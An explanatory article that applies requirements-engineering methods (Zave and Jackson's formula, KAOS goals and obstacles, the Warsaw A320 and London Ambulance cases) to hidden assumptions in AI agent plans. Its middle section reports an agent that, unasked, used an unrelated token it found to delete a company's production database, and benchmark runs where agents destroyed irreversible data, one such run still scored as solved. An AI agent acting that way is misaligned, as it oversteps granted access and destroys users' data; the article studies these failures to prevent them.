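# Finding and Monitoring the Hidden Environmental Assumptions in AI Agent Plans

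## Goals, domain assumptions and obstacles

An AI agent is a program that plans the steps of a task and carries them out with tools, such as a web search or a payment service. Every plan depends on conditions outside the program, such as the password still working or the file labelled "backup" containing a backup. Agents seldom write these conditions down. When one is false, an agent can carry out each step as planned and still fail or do harm. In 2026 an agent deleted a production database, which holds the live data for a running service.

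Ordinary software has the same weakness, and requirements engineering has studied it since the early 1990s. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) defines requirements engineering as the part of software development that determines which needs a system should serve and how the system must behave to meet them. The field's methods for finding hidden assumptions use a small set of terms, most of which are older than language models.

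### Why correct software can fail

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the basic scheme at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, among them who controls an event. Their 1997 paper, *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, separates three kinds of statement. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment, meaning the part of the world that matters to the project. A specification, S, describes how the machine should behave at the point where it meets the environment. Domain knowledge, K, consists of statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. The three belong together in one formula:

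S, K ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that one can prove the statement on its right from those on its left. S alone is not enough to prove R, because S concerns the machine and R concerns the world.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a coin-operated turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of coins. The computer can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It cannot detect a person walking in or make anyone pay. The software therefore relies on two facts about the turnstile. Nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, once for each entry, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, software that locks the barrier whenever the number of pushes reaches the number of coins will meet the requirement. If a visitor climbs over the barrier,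 the first fact is false, and the zoo loses the fee even though the software still meets its specification.

*Shared phenomena* are events that both the machine and the environment take part in, such as the coin and the lock signal. A specification may mention only shared phenomena, may constrain only the events that the machine controls, and may not refer to the future.

Zave and Jackson set a higher standard for S than for K. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes their five conditions for finished requirements work. Two of them require proofs, one that S and K together yield R and one that S and K do not contradict each other. The second matters because anything follows from a contradiction. For the truth of K, the conditions require only that someone has "checked informally" each statement, so the conclusion can be no more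 certain than that check. One check is also not enough, because assumptions can change. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine learning, lists assumptions that change over time and assumptions that developers never spelled out among the common sources of failure.

### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people on board ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The Main Commission, the Polish body that investigated the crash, published its findings in 1994 as *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw*.

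An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, spoilers (panels on the wings that rise to reduce lift) and thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the A320's control logic kept them locked until signals from the landing gear indicated a landing. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs were compressed, which required a load of at least 6,300 kg on each leg. The spoilers unlocked only with the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both legs.

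The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in about 20 knots fast, as their manual allowed. They banked to the right against a crosswind. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, and the left landing gear made recorded contact only nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the pilots could not override the lock. The wheel brakes began working about four seconds later. With 1,275 metres of wet runway left, the aircraft could not stop. It crossed the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

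For the reversers, the scheme fits as follows:

- R: the reversers are available when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the software unlocks the reversers when, and only when, both shock absorbers signal compression.
- K: both shock absorbers signal compression when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

The requirement R follows from the specification S and the domain assumption K by simple substitution. The aircraft was in working order and its logic met S, but K was false for nine seconds.

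Many accounts of the accident pick out a different assumption. Van Lamsweerde, following Jackson, suggests in *From Worlds to Machines* that the designers relied on the wheels turning exactly when the aircraft moves along the runway. This assumption fails during aquaplaning, when tyres slide on a film of water. According to the passages Peter Ladkin annotated in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the aircraft did aquaplane during the landing roll, probably from its beginning, but the investigators traced the nine-second delay to the left shock absorber. Both assumptions failed in the rain and crosswind, and the failure of the less famous one, about the shock absorber, used up more runway.

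The Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident and the design of the braking logic as a contributing factor. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have broken off the landing. The accident is good evidence that a false K can cause a failure even when the software meets its specification, but it doesn't show that the false K was the only cause.

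### Splitting a goal until each part has an owner

Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues at the University of Louvain built a method on these ideas, KAOS, short for "Keep All Objectives Satisfied". It starts from goals. A goal is a statement of what should be true, which the components of a system bring about together. A component is any party that can take responsibility for a goal: a program, a device, a person. (Requirements engineers usually write "agent" for this, which invites confusion with AI agents.)

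A broad goal such as safe transport needs many components, and no single one can answer for it. The engineer therefore splits each goal into subgoals, and those into smaller ones, until every leaf of the resulting tree belongs to one component. Van Lamsweerde (2012), in *Risk-Driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, a lecture course, takes the doors of an airport train. The top goal is that the doors stay closed while the train is moving. A train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero, so the goal becomes "doors closed whenever the speed is not zero". That splits into three leaves:

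- The train controller, a program, keeps the door state at "closed" whenever the measured speed is not zero.
- The speed sensor reports the train's real speed.
- The door actuator keeps the doors physically closed exactly when the door state is "closed".

The leaf assigned to the software is a requirement. The other two are assigned to the environment and are assumptions, which the controller depends on but cannot enforce. "Requirement" has a narrower meaning in KAOS than in Zave and Jackson's scheme, where R covers the whole wish. That wish would be a goal in KAOS.

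A good split of a goal into subgoals is complete, meaning that the subgoals and known facts about the domain together guarantee the parent goal. It also contains no contradictions and nothing unnecessary. A goal often has more than one good split. For example, trains avoid collisions if no two ever occupy the same block of track, or if each keeps its worst-case stopping distance from the next. Which split is chosen determines what the system has to assume.

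The fact about movement and speed is a domain property, a statement about the world that is true whatever the software does and that nobody can negotiate or weaken. A domain assumption is a condition on the environment that the design relies on and that may turn out to be false. Some assumptions concern behaviour, such as a driver pressing the accelerator to pull away, and training or written procedures may make that behaviour more likely. Others concern circumstances, as in van Lamsweerde's example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 °C.

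Older usage doesn't clearly separate domain properties from domain assumptions. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course summary of the 1997 paper, treats "domain knowledge" and "domain assumption" as synonyms. The distinction is worth keeping because people question assumptions but tend not to question properties. An engineer could easily mistake the assumption "The wheels turn when the aircraft moves" for a property because it looks like physics.

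### Obstacles

An obstacle is a condition that can occur in the domain and that, if it does, prevents a goal from being met. Van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, define it in two parts. Write O for the obstacle, G for the goal and Dom for the known domain properties:

- {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G: if O occurs, then given the domain properties, G fails.
- Dom ⊭ ¬O: the domain properties do not rule O out.

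(The sign ⊨ means "guarantees", ⊭ means "does not guarantee" and ¬ means "not".) Without the second part, impossible conditions would also count as obstacles. For example, a train door being open and closed at once would "obstruct" every goal, since anything follows from a contradiction.

Van Lamsweerde's example of a handbrake controller illustrates both parts. The controller has to release the brake when the driver wants to pull away. It cannot detect the driver's intention, so it uses the motor's speed. The design therefore relies on the assumption that the motor speeds up only when the driver presses the accelerator. But a car's motor also speeds up when the air conditioning starts. Let O be "the air conditioning starts while the driver's foot is off the pedal". Given that domain property, O makes the assumption false, and nothing known about cars rules O out. O is very likely on a hot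 day, and the handbrake then releases even though the driver meant to stay put. The designers could exclude this case in the controller's logic or have the driver press a button to release the brake instead.

Human mistakes can be obstacles, just as physical events can. Van Lamsweerde and Letier analyse a nuclear plant in which a safety system injects coolant when water pressure falls too low. Operators can block the injection during normal start-up and cool-down. One assumption in the design is that they press the block button only at those times. Negating this assumption gives the obstacle that an operator presses the button at the wrong time. Another obstacle is that an operator forgets to press reset afterwards.

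A set of obstacles is *domain-complete* when the absence of all of them, given the known domain properties, guarantees the goal.

### Always, eventually and next

Goals and obstacles concern what happens over time, so engineers who want a computer to check them write them in temporal logic. This logic adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". "Always P" (□P) means P holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually P" (◇P) means P holds now or at some later moment. "Next P" (○P) means P holds in the state immediately after this one.

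The train-door goal is an "always" statement: always, if the train is moving, its doors are closed. "Next" suits immediate obligations, as when a high-water signal must switch on a pump. "Eventually" usually comes with a deadline. In a model of ambulance dispatch, van Lamsweerde's paper *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* has the goal that, whenever someone reports an incident, an ambulance is on the scene within 14 minutes:

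IncidentReported ⇒ ◇≤14 min AmbulanceOnScene

The double arrow means that the implication holds always, not just once.

Negation swaps "always" and "eventually". If "always P" is false, then P eventually fails, so an obstacle to the door goal has the form "at some moment the train is moving with a door open". A program monitoring a running system can detect that an "always" goal has failed as soon as it observes one violation. No finite period of monitoring can show that an "eventually" goal with no deadline has failed, because the event might still happen. Adding a deadline lets the program detect failure when the deadline passes without the event.

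### Language-model agents in the same terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text in response to input. An LLM agent combines this model with tools, a plan and a loop. Tools are functions the model can call, for instance to query a database or send a message. The plan is the series of steps the model proposes for the task, in writing or implicitly. The loop runs these steps by having the model call a tool, receive the result as text and choose what to do next, until it judges the task finished.

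*Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) applies Zave and Jackson's formula to such agents and uses business travel as one of its two cases. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) treats a tool call as a shared phenomenon, like a click on a button. The table compares the Warsaw landing with a simple agent that books a train.

| Term | A320 at Warsaw | Agent booking a train |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reversers available exactly when the aircraft is on the runway | The traveller holds a valid ticket for a train that arrives before the meeting |
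| Specification | Unlock on compression signals from both legs | The plan: search, choose a train, call the booking service |
| Shared phenomena | Landing-gear signals, unlock command | Tool calls and the text they return |
| Domain assumption | Both legs compress whenever the aircraft is on the runway | A reply of "success" means that the railway has issued the ticket |
| Obstacle | Lift keeps the left leg extended | The service accepts the request and the payment fails later |

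Park singles out the assumption in the last column, "execution equals success", in which the agent concludes from a successful call that the world has changed as intended. Park proposes checking the actual state after each action and feeding the result into the next step. The two case studies are worked designs and include no measured failure rates. Checking afterwards also suits some actions better than others, since an agent can repeat a failed booking but may be unable to undo a wrong deletion.

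The match is looser in other places. A conventional specification exists before the software runs, and an engineer can examine the argument from S and K to R. An agent forms its plan at runtime, often from a vague request, and possibly no one has examined it. K is also harder to find. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current agents hold their knowledge of the world implicitly in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and some of it is unreliable. The conditions under which a tool works exist only as descriptions in ordinary language. *4D-ARE* (2026) objects that goal-oriented methods assume components that behave consistently, whereas an LLM agent may act differently on the same request. This is a real limit, because engineers can establish by testing and proof that an aircraft computer's software meets S, but they have to assume that an LLM agent does.

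### The qualification problem

An agent cannot list everything its plan depends on, for a reason John McCarthy explained in a 1980 paper. Classical planning programs give each action preconditions, which must hold just before the action for it to have its intended effect. McCarthy used the example of crossing a river in a rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. One can keep adding conditions until the rule for using a boat is almost impossible to apply, and still think of more. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

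The same applies to deleting an old file. It must be the right file, and one that no other program needs. If a backup is the safeguard, it must exist, be readable and be stored where the delete command won't erase it.

McCarthy's own proposal, circumscription, was a form of default reasoning. The reasoner assumes that the only obstacles to an action are those the known facts imply, and withdraws its conclusion that the action will work if a new fact undermines it. People make a similar assumption when they cross a river in a rowboat without inspecting every part of it.

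Obstacle analysis is a smaller task than listing every precondition. It starts from one goal and looks for conditions that would defeat it, given the recorded domain properties. That search can finish, but as van Lamsweerde and Letier acknowledge, the result is complete only relative to those properties. If nobody has recorded that air conditioning speeds up a car's motor, no derivation from the recorded properties will identify the hot summer day as an obstacle.

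## A deleted production database, and how often agents act on unchecked assumptions

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. The date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider.

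The founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The command is the same in both accounts, but they differ on access tokens and backups.

### The deletion

The agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the service where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch: a password or key was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is the storage where a service keeps its persistent data, as Railway's *Using Volumes* explains.

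For this the agent needed an API token. An API is the interface through which programs send commands to a service, and a token is a key that proves the sender has access. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command "volumeDelete" and the ID of a volume. Railway's API carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation, and deleted the volume, which held the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

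Neither account explains how the agent came to use the ID of a production volume. The agent may have picked the wrong ID, in which case looking it up would have exposed the mistake. Or staging and production may have shared one volume, in which case the agent would also have had to find out what else used it.

Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same request deleted them too. The newest backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

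### The recovery

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS had restored its three-month-old backup and was operating with large gaps in its data.

Railway restored the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reproduces a 27 April post in which Crane passes on the news from Cooper. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data again. Besides customers' own backups, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, which suggests that the loss was less complete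 than it appeared to Crane. The post doesn't specify which copy Railway restored.

Before the incident, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays deleting backups.

Crane and Abdelwahab still disagree about whether Railway's tokens can be restricted. Crane writes that they can't, so every token has full access. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including tokens limited to one project or one environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. On either account, a token meant for managing domains could delete production data. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

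### Whose assumptions were false

The agent's plan was only one of several things that rested on a false assumption. PocketOS and Railway had made theirs earlier.

| Who relied on it | Assumption | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its plan | Deleting this volume affects only staging | The volume held production data |
| PocketOS | A token created for managing domains can only manage domains | The token gave access to the whole account |
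| PocketOS | The volume's backups remain available if the volume goes | The same request removed them or put them out of reach |
| PocketOS | Written rules and Cursor's guardrails prevent destructive actions | The agent sent the command and nothing stopped it |
| Railway | Whoever sends a valid delete request means it | The user had not asked for any deletion |
| Railway | Customers choose a token that fits the job | The easiest path led to the broadest token |
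| PocketOS, after the deletion | The last three months of data may be gone for good | Railway recovered the data |

The evidence for these rows varies. Crane states that PocketOS had no idea what the token could do. We infer from the age of the next best copy that the company relied on the volume's backups.

The assumption about rules and guardrails was already doubtful before April. Crane's own statement mentions a case from December 2025 in which an agent deleted files despite an instruction to run nothing, and a Cursor team member then acknowledged a critical bug. The wording of the rules was also a weakness, because the rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a volume through Railway's API clearly goes against the purpose of that rule, but it is not a git command.

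Railway built its API for people and the scripts they wrote. Abdelwahab observes that a human who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift. Cooper's remark about tests may have reflected a similar gap. The tests Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own AI assistant, which holds destructive changes for the user to review, but Cursor's agent did not go through that assistant.

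The damage happened only because several of these assumptions were false at once. The agent's mistake about staging would have produced an error message if the token had been limited to domain operations. If the API had delayed deletions by 48 hours, PocketOS could have undone this one the same afternoon.

### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, its reply began with a rule against guessing and continued, "that's exactly what I did. I guessed". According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would be limited to staging, without checking whether environments shared the volume ID or reading Railway's documentation.

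The reply is weak evidence of what the model had computed before the deletion, though Crane presents it as a confession. The model generated it afterwards, from a conversation that by then contained the rules, the command and a question about why it had acted. An apology in these terms is a likely continuation of such a conversation, whatever led to the command. The word "guessed" echoes the rule at the top of the reply. In a short item, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, The Verge recommends treating the details with caution because some of them come from the chatbot itself.

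Parts of the reply could be checked against a log of the agent's tool calls, which would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume. The log could not show whether the model had guessed about staging. Text the model generated just before the command would be better evidence of that, though it would not show the computation directly. Crane's statement includes no such text.

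The model's processing may never have addressed which environment the volume belonged to. The plan depended on the answer either way, so the first row of the table is justified even without the confession.

### What counts as a false assumption

To find out how common such errors are, researchers have to sort failures into classes, and the result depends heavily on how they define those classes. Two studies from 2026 classified failures in thousands of agent runs. A run is the complete record of one attempt at a task, including each action and the response to it.

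Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, use seven classes of failure. A run falls under "false assumption" when the agent treats something as generally true without checking whether it holds in the case at hand. "Environment" failures are those in which the world changes or misbehaves during the run, or in which the agent doesn't register what has happened to it. Two of their database examples make the difference clear:

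- An agent assumes that every table has a column called "created_at" and keeps writing queries that use such columns. This is a false assumption.
- Someone renames the columns after the agent has read the database's structure, and the agent goes on using the old names. This is an environment failure.

The agent's belief was false from the start in the first example and became false in the second. Requirements engineers would call both false domain assumptions. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a single check before acting would catch the first error, while the second calls for checking again later. But an estimate of how often agents fail because the world is not as their plan requires should include both classes, since the "false assumption" figure alone will be too low.

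In another respect the class is too broad, because it also covers agents that lose track of their own reasoning in a long task. In one of the sample runs, the agent simply misread a page. It had to count customer reviews, saw "126 records found" on a page listing reviews by product, and answered 126.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) divide errors much more finely, into 88 classes in ten families. The class "false assumption", in the family of reasoning errors, means that the agent assumed an untrue fact about the code, the environment or its state. "Unchecked state" means that the agent assumed something about the state of the environment without checking it. This class is in the family of tool and environment errors, as is a separate class for wrong assumptions about the operating system or installed software.

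These classes overlap. The PocketOS deletion would fit "false assumption" and "unchecked state" equally well, and it would also fit "wrong target" and "destructive action" in the action-error family. A labeller who may choose only one class has little basis for choosing.

### The shares

The two studies differ in their tasks and in what they count.

| | Wang and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
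|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Websites, operating-system commands, database queries, simulated robot arms | Terminal tasks, repairs to real software, analysis of biological data |
| Models | GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi K2; eight Claude, Gemini and GPT models for biology |
| Runs | 3,132, of which 1,995 failed | 2,518 |
| What they classified | One main cause for each failed run | 6,967 single mistakes, from the terminal and software tasks |
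| Who labelled | A language model; human experts checked its method on 40 runs | People located the mistakes; a language model classified them |
| Shares | False assumption: 1.4% (GPT, websites), 5.4% (Claude, websites), 7.5% (GPT, databases) | Reasoning family, with "false assumption": 10.8%. Tool and environment family, with "unchecked state": 6.9% |

Wang and colleagues' highest figure, 7.5%, amounts to only four of the 53 database runs that GPT-5-mini failed, out of 84 in total. Environment failures were more common, at 11.3% of failed runs on websites and 17.3% on operating-system tasks. Some of the paper's other numbers are inconsistent. In its main chart, false assumptions and two kinds of memory problem together account for 27.5% of failures, but the appendix's figures for the two models imply about 15%. Some captions also name older models than the text does.

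The family shares from Rahman and colleagues are upper limits for the two classes of interest, because the reasoning family also includes misdiagnosed bugs and invented facts, and the tool and environment family also includes missing installations and exhausted quotas. The two families together account for 1,228 mistakes, or 17.6%, and the two classes make up an unknown part of that.

The study doesn't rely on its single classes, which were hard to assign consistently. When a second language model classified the same mistakes, the two models agreed on the exact class with a kappa of only 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For the ten families, kappa was 0.66. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.84 between their language model and a human expert, with seven classes and 40 runs, but only 0.61 between two human experts.

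A larger problem is that failures involving false assumptions can be classified under other labels. Planning errors are the most common type in Wang and colleagues' results, accounting for 64.9% of failures for the GPT model and 46.5% for Claude. According to the project page for the benchmark, HORIZON, the judging model selects one primary type per failed run. One of the paper's examples of a planning error is an agent that drops a backup before a database migration has finished, so nothing is left when the migration fails. That is bad planning, but the agent also wrongly assumed that the migration would succeed.

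A third study, *Failure as a Process* (2026), gives a much higher figure. It examines coding agents that work through a command line and looks for the decisive error in each failed run. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary (2026), "false premises" triggered 30.7% of these errors, more than any other cause. A false premise is an unverified assumption that the agent commits to, for example about the environment or the codebase. Obstacles in the environment account for another 9.4% of the errors.

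The gap between roughly 5% and 31% probably comes more from the question asked than from the agents. Looking for what triggered a failure reveals assumptions that a label such as "planning error" would hide. Rahman and colleagues support this with evidence that separates fresh mistakes from those that follow from an earlier one. Fresh mistakes make up 69% of the reasoning family and 75% of the tool and environment family, but only 35% of the much larger family of action errors. Many of the invalid commands that fill the action family are therefore consequences of something the agent got wrong several steps earlier.

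### How long the error stays hidden

A false assumption does the most harm when nothing contradicts it. In a run from *Failure as a Process*, an agent tried to change into a software project's directory at its second step. The command failed but printed nothing, so the agent assumed it had worked and built a website in the wrong directory. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository.

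Mistakes like this often go unnoticed. In Rahman and colleagues' data, among runs with a clear first mistake, the agent never recovered from it in 69.5% and never noticed it in 38.5%. When an agent did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct.

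Feedback from the environment seems to matter more than the agent's own ability to notice mistakes. Agents repairing software overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task about three times in four, because failing tests showed them that something was wrong. Agents on terminal tasks noticed more of their mistakes but solved fewer than a fifth of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues consider this contrast preliminary because the samples are small. But it fits the PocketOS case, where Railway's API accepted the request and deleted the data without warning.

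The study also searched all its runs for unsafe actions, including runs that had passed. The main judging model flagged 65. Three quarters of them were irreversible, 13 of them destroyed databases, and in 97% the agent had acknowledged no risk. In one run the disk was full, and the agent made room by clearing the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. It is uncertain how many solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action, because the count ranges from 3 to 14 depending on the judging model.

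### From benchmark runs to deployed agents

These percentages are shares of failures or mistakes, so they don't measure how often agents act on unchecked assumptions. Most unchecked assumptions are presumably true, and these studies would not count a case where an agent deleted a volume without checking and happened to delete the right one. To measure how often agents act on unchecked assumptions, researchers would also have to go through successful runs and list the conditions that each action relied on.

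The way Wang and colleagues chose tasks for websites and operating systems probably makes false assumptions look rarer than they are. They started from short tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved and then made them longer. This would have excluded any task whose short version the model failed because of a false assumption, and it favours failures that come with length, such as poor planning and forgetting. Most of the models also date from 2025, and newer ones may fail less often or in other ways.

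Finally, deployed agents work in environments that other people have set up. Both studies label what the agent did, and Rahman and colleagues explicitly do not judge the environment's responses. Their method could find the PocketOS agent's mistake about the staging volume, but it would have no label for the company misjudging its own token or for the cloud provider's API treating every valid request as intended.

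## Deriving obstacles by hand for the London ambulance system

In October 1992 the London Ambulance Service switched to a computer system that chose and dispatched ambulances, and within hours the system was losing track of them. An official inquiry documented the failure in such detail that researchers still use the case to test methods for finding hidden assumptions. Van Lamsweerde and Letier were among the first to do so, and they worked through the system by hand.

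### The failure of October and November 1992

The service covered about 600 square miles and received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day. Under the old system, staff wrote each call on a form, a conveyor belt carried the forms across the control room, and an allocator used notes on each ambulance's location to choose which one to send. By the national standard, this should have taken three minutes at most, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The new system was meant to automate nearly all of this. It tracked vehicles by radio, worked out which free ambulance was nearest, and sent the order to a terminal in the vehicle or a printer at the station. Crews pressed buttons on the terminal to report each change in their status.

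At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October the service gave up its paper backup, stopped operating as three separate divisions and began to rely only on the ambulances the software proposed. As calls increased, wrong ambulance positions and statuses accumulated, and the new layout of the control room made it hard for staff to correct them. The software sent several ambulances to one incident or failed to send the nearest ambulance. It produced warning messages faster than staff could clear them, the backlog slowed the system down, and people still waiting called again. The average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

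On the afternoon of 27 October the service returned to a partly manual method. Early on 4 November the computers stopped altogether. A programmer had left in some code that used up a little of the server's memory with every dispatch, and the standby server did not take over.

The number of resulting deaths is uncertain. *Safety failure*, a page on a University of Cambridge site, repeats the belief that the collapse caused about 20 deaths. The inquiry team noted that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

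The memory fault was an ordinary programming error. On 26 and 27 October, by contrast, the inquiry team found that the system "did what it had been designed to do". The design relied on several conditions that were false:

- The system has near-perfect information about where every ambulance is and whether it is free. In practice, radio black spots and lost messages left gaps.
- Crews press the right buttons, at the right time and in the right order. Some forgot under pressure, and others gave up after repeated transmission problems.
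- The radio network can carry the extra traffic. Nobody had done the calculation.
- The crew and vehicle that the software selects are the ones that go. Stations were used to deciding this themselves, and managers believed that the computer would end the practice.

The vehicle-tracking equipment was about as reliable as such equipment could be in a city. The software should have coped with an occasional wrong position, but no one had tried to work out in advance what wrong data would do.

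### Regression, step by step

Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), give a procedure for finding such conditions before anyone builds the software. The paper expands their 1998 conference paper, *Integrating obstacles in goal-driven requirements engineering*. They split the goal "every incident is resolved" into leaf goals for the dispatch software, the radio network, the ambulance crew and other components. They then looked for obstacles to these leaf goals, because the negation of a broad goal is too vague to be useful.

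The main technique, regression, works backwards from the failure of a goal to conditions that would cause it. One example goal, assigned to the crew, is that if an ambulance intervenes at an incident, the incident is eventually resolved.

Intervention ⇒ ◇ Resolved

1. **Negate the goal.** The result is ◇ (Intervention ∧ □ ¬Resolved), where ∧ means "and". At some moment an ambulance intervenes at an incident that is never resolved. This is already an obstacle, but it gives no hint of a cause.
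2. **Find a domain property that matches part of the negation.** An incident is resolved only if every injured patient has received the equipment they critically need. Turned around, the property is that if some injured patient has not received critical equipment, the incident is not resolved. Its conclusion, "not resolved", matches the last part of the negated goal.
3. **Substitute the premise.** Replacing "not resolved" with the premise of the property gives a new obstacle: an ambulance intervenes, and some injured patient never receives critical equipment.
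4. **Repeat with another property.** If the crew uses a piece of equipment on a patient, it comes from the ambulance and no other patient is using it. Turned around, a piece that is not in the ambulance, or is in use on someone else, is not used on this patient. Substituting again gives a more specific obstacle: every suitable piece of equipment in the ambulance is in use on another patient, or there was none on board to begin with.

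In general, if an obstacle contains a condition L, and a domain property A ⇒ C has a conclusion C that matches L, the engineer may replace L with A. Since A guarantees C, the new obstacle guarantees the old one, and therefore the failure of the goal. The rule applies only where L is under an even number of negations, or none, because an odd number would reverse the implication. The engineer must also check that each new obstacle is possible in the domain.

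At each step the engineer can go back and choose a different property. For example, resolving an incident also requires that every injured patient be admitted to a hospital, and starting from that property leads to obstacles such as a hospital with no free bed.

The engineers don't need a full list of domain properties to begin. For a goal of the form "if C, then eventually T", they can ask people who know the work what has to be true for T to happen, and then negate each answer. A dispatcher could answer this without knowing any logic.

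### Refining obstacles until someone can judge them

An obstacle such as "the patient does not receive critical care" is too general for anyone to estimate how often it will happen. Engineers therefore split obstacles into smaller ones, much as they split goals. In an OR-refinement, any one of the smaller obstacles is enough to cause the larger one, while in an AND-refinement they must all occur together. The stoppage of 4 November would be split by AND-refinement, because it happened only when the main server crashed and the standby failed to take over.

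Part of the tree that van Lamsweerde and Letier derived for the crew's goal looks like this, with all branches being alternatives:

- Critical care not given to a patient
  - Too little equipment in the ambulance: wrong information about the incident, equipment unavailable, or the wrong equipment taken
  - Equipment available but not used: wrong information about the patient, or equipment out of order
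- Patient not admitted to hospital
  - Patient never taken there, for example because the ambulance is full
  - Patient taken there but not admitted: no free bed, or a free bed that nobody assigns

The branch "equipment available but not used" comes from a procedure for completing a set of obstacles. The engineer writes down the case in which the goal fails even though none of the known obstacles has occurred. If the domain properties rule this case out, the set is domain-complete. If they don't, the case is another obstacle, which the engineer then refines.

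Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models* (2014) describes the leaves of such a tree as obstacles whose likelihood experts can estimate more easily. The 2000 method does not include a way to make those estimates. In 2012, *A Probabilistic Framework for Goal-Oriented Risk Analysis*, also by Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, still described this step as poorly supported.

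Refinement can also stop earlier, as soon as the engineers know enough to choose a countermeasure. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stopped after negating the goal that the tracking system reports accurate positions. Going further would have required technical knowledge of the tracking equipment, and the dispatch software has to cope with a wrong position whatever the cause.

### Patterns and rules of thumb

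Many regressions have the same logical form, so van Lamsweerde and Letier worked out the common ones in advance and proved them correct with a verification program. Each *obstruction pattern* combines a type of goal with a type of domain property and gives the obstacle that follows. The engineer can then fill in the particulars instead of deriving the obstacle by hand.

Take the goal that an ambulance mobilised within 11 minutes' drive of an incident gets there within 11 minutes. With the three minutes allowed for mobilisation, this makes up the 14-minute standard. One pattern covers goals that can be reached only if some condition persists until the end. Its obstacle is that the condition stops holding too early. The analysts found two such conditions:

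- The ambulance stays assigned to the incident. The obstacle is that someone cancels the order or changes the destination, or that the crew forgets it.
- The remaining driving time keeps falling. The obstacle is that the ambulance stops or goes the wrong way, because of a breakdown, traffic, a diversion or a crew lost in unfamiliar territory.

Unfamiliar territory was a problem in 1992. The software allocated ambulances across the whole of London, so crews often had to work further and further from their home stations.

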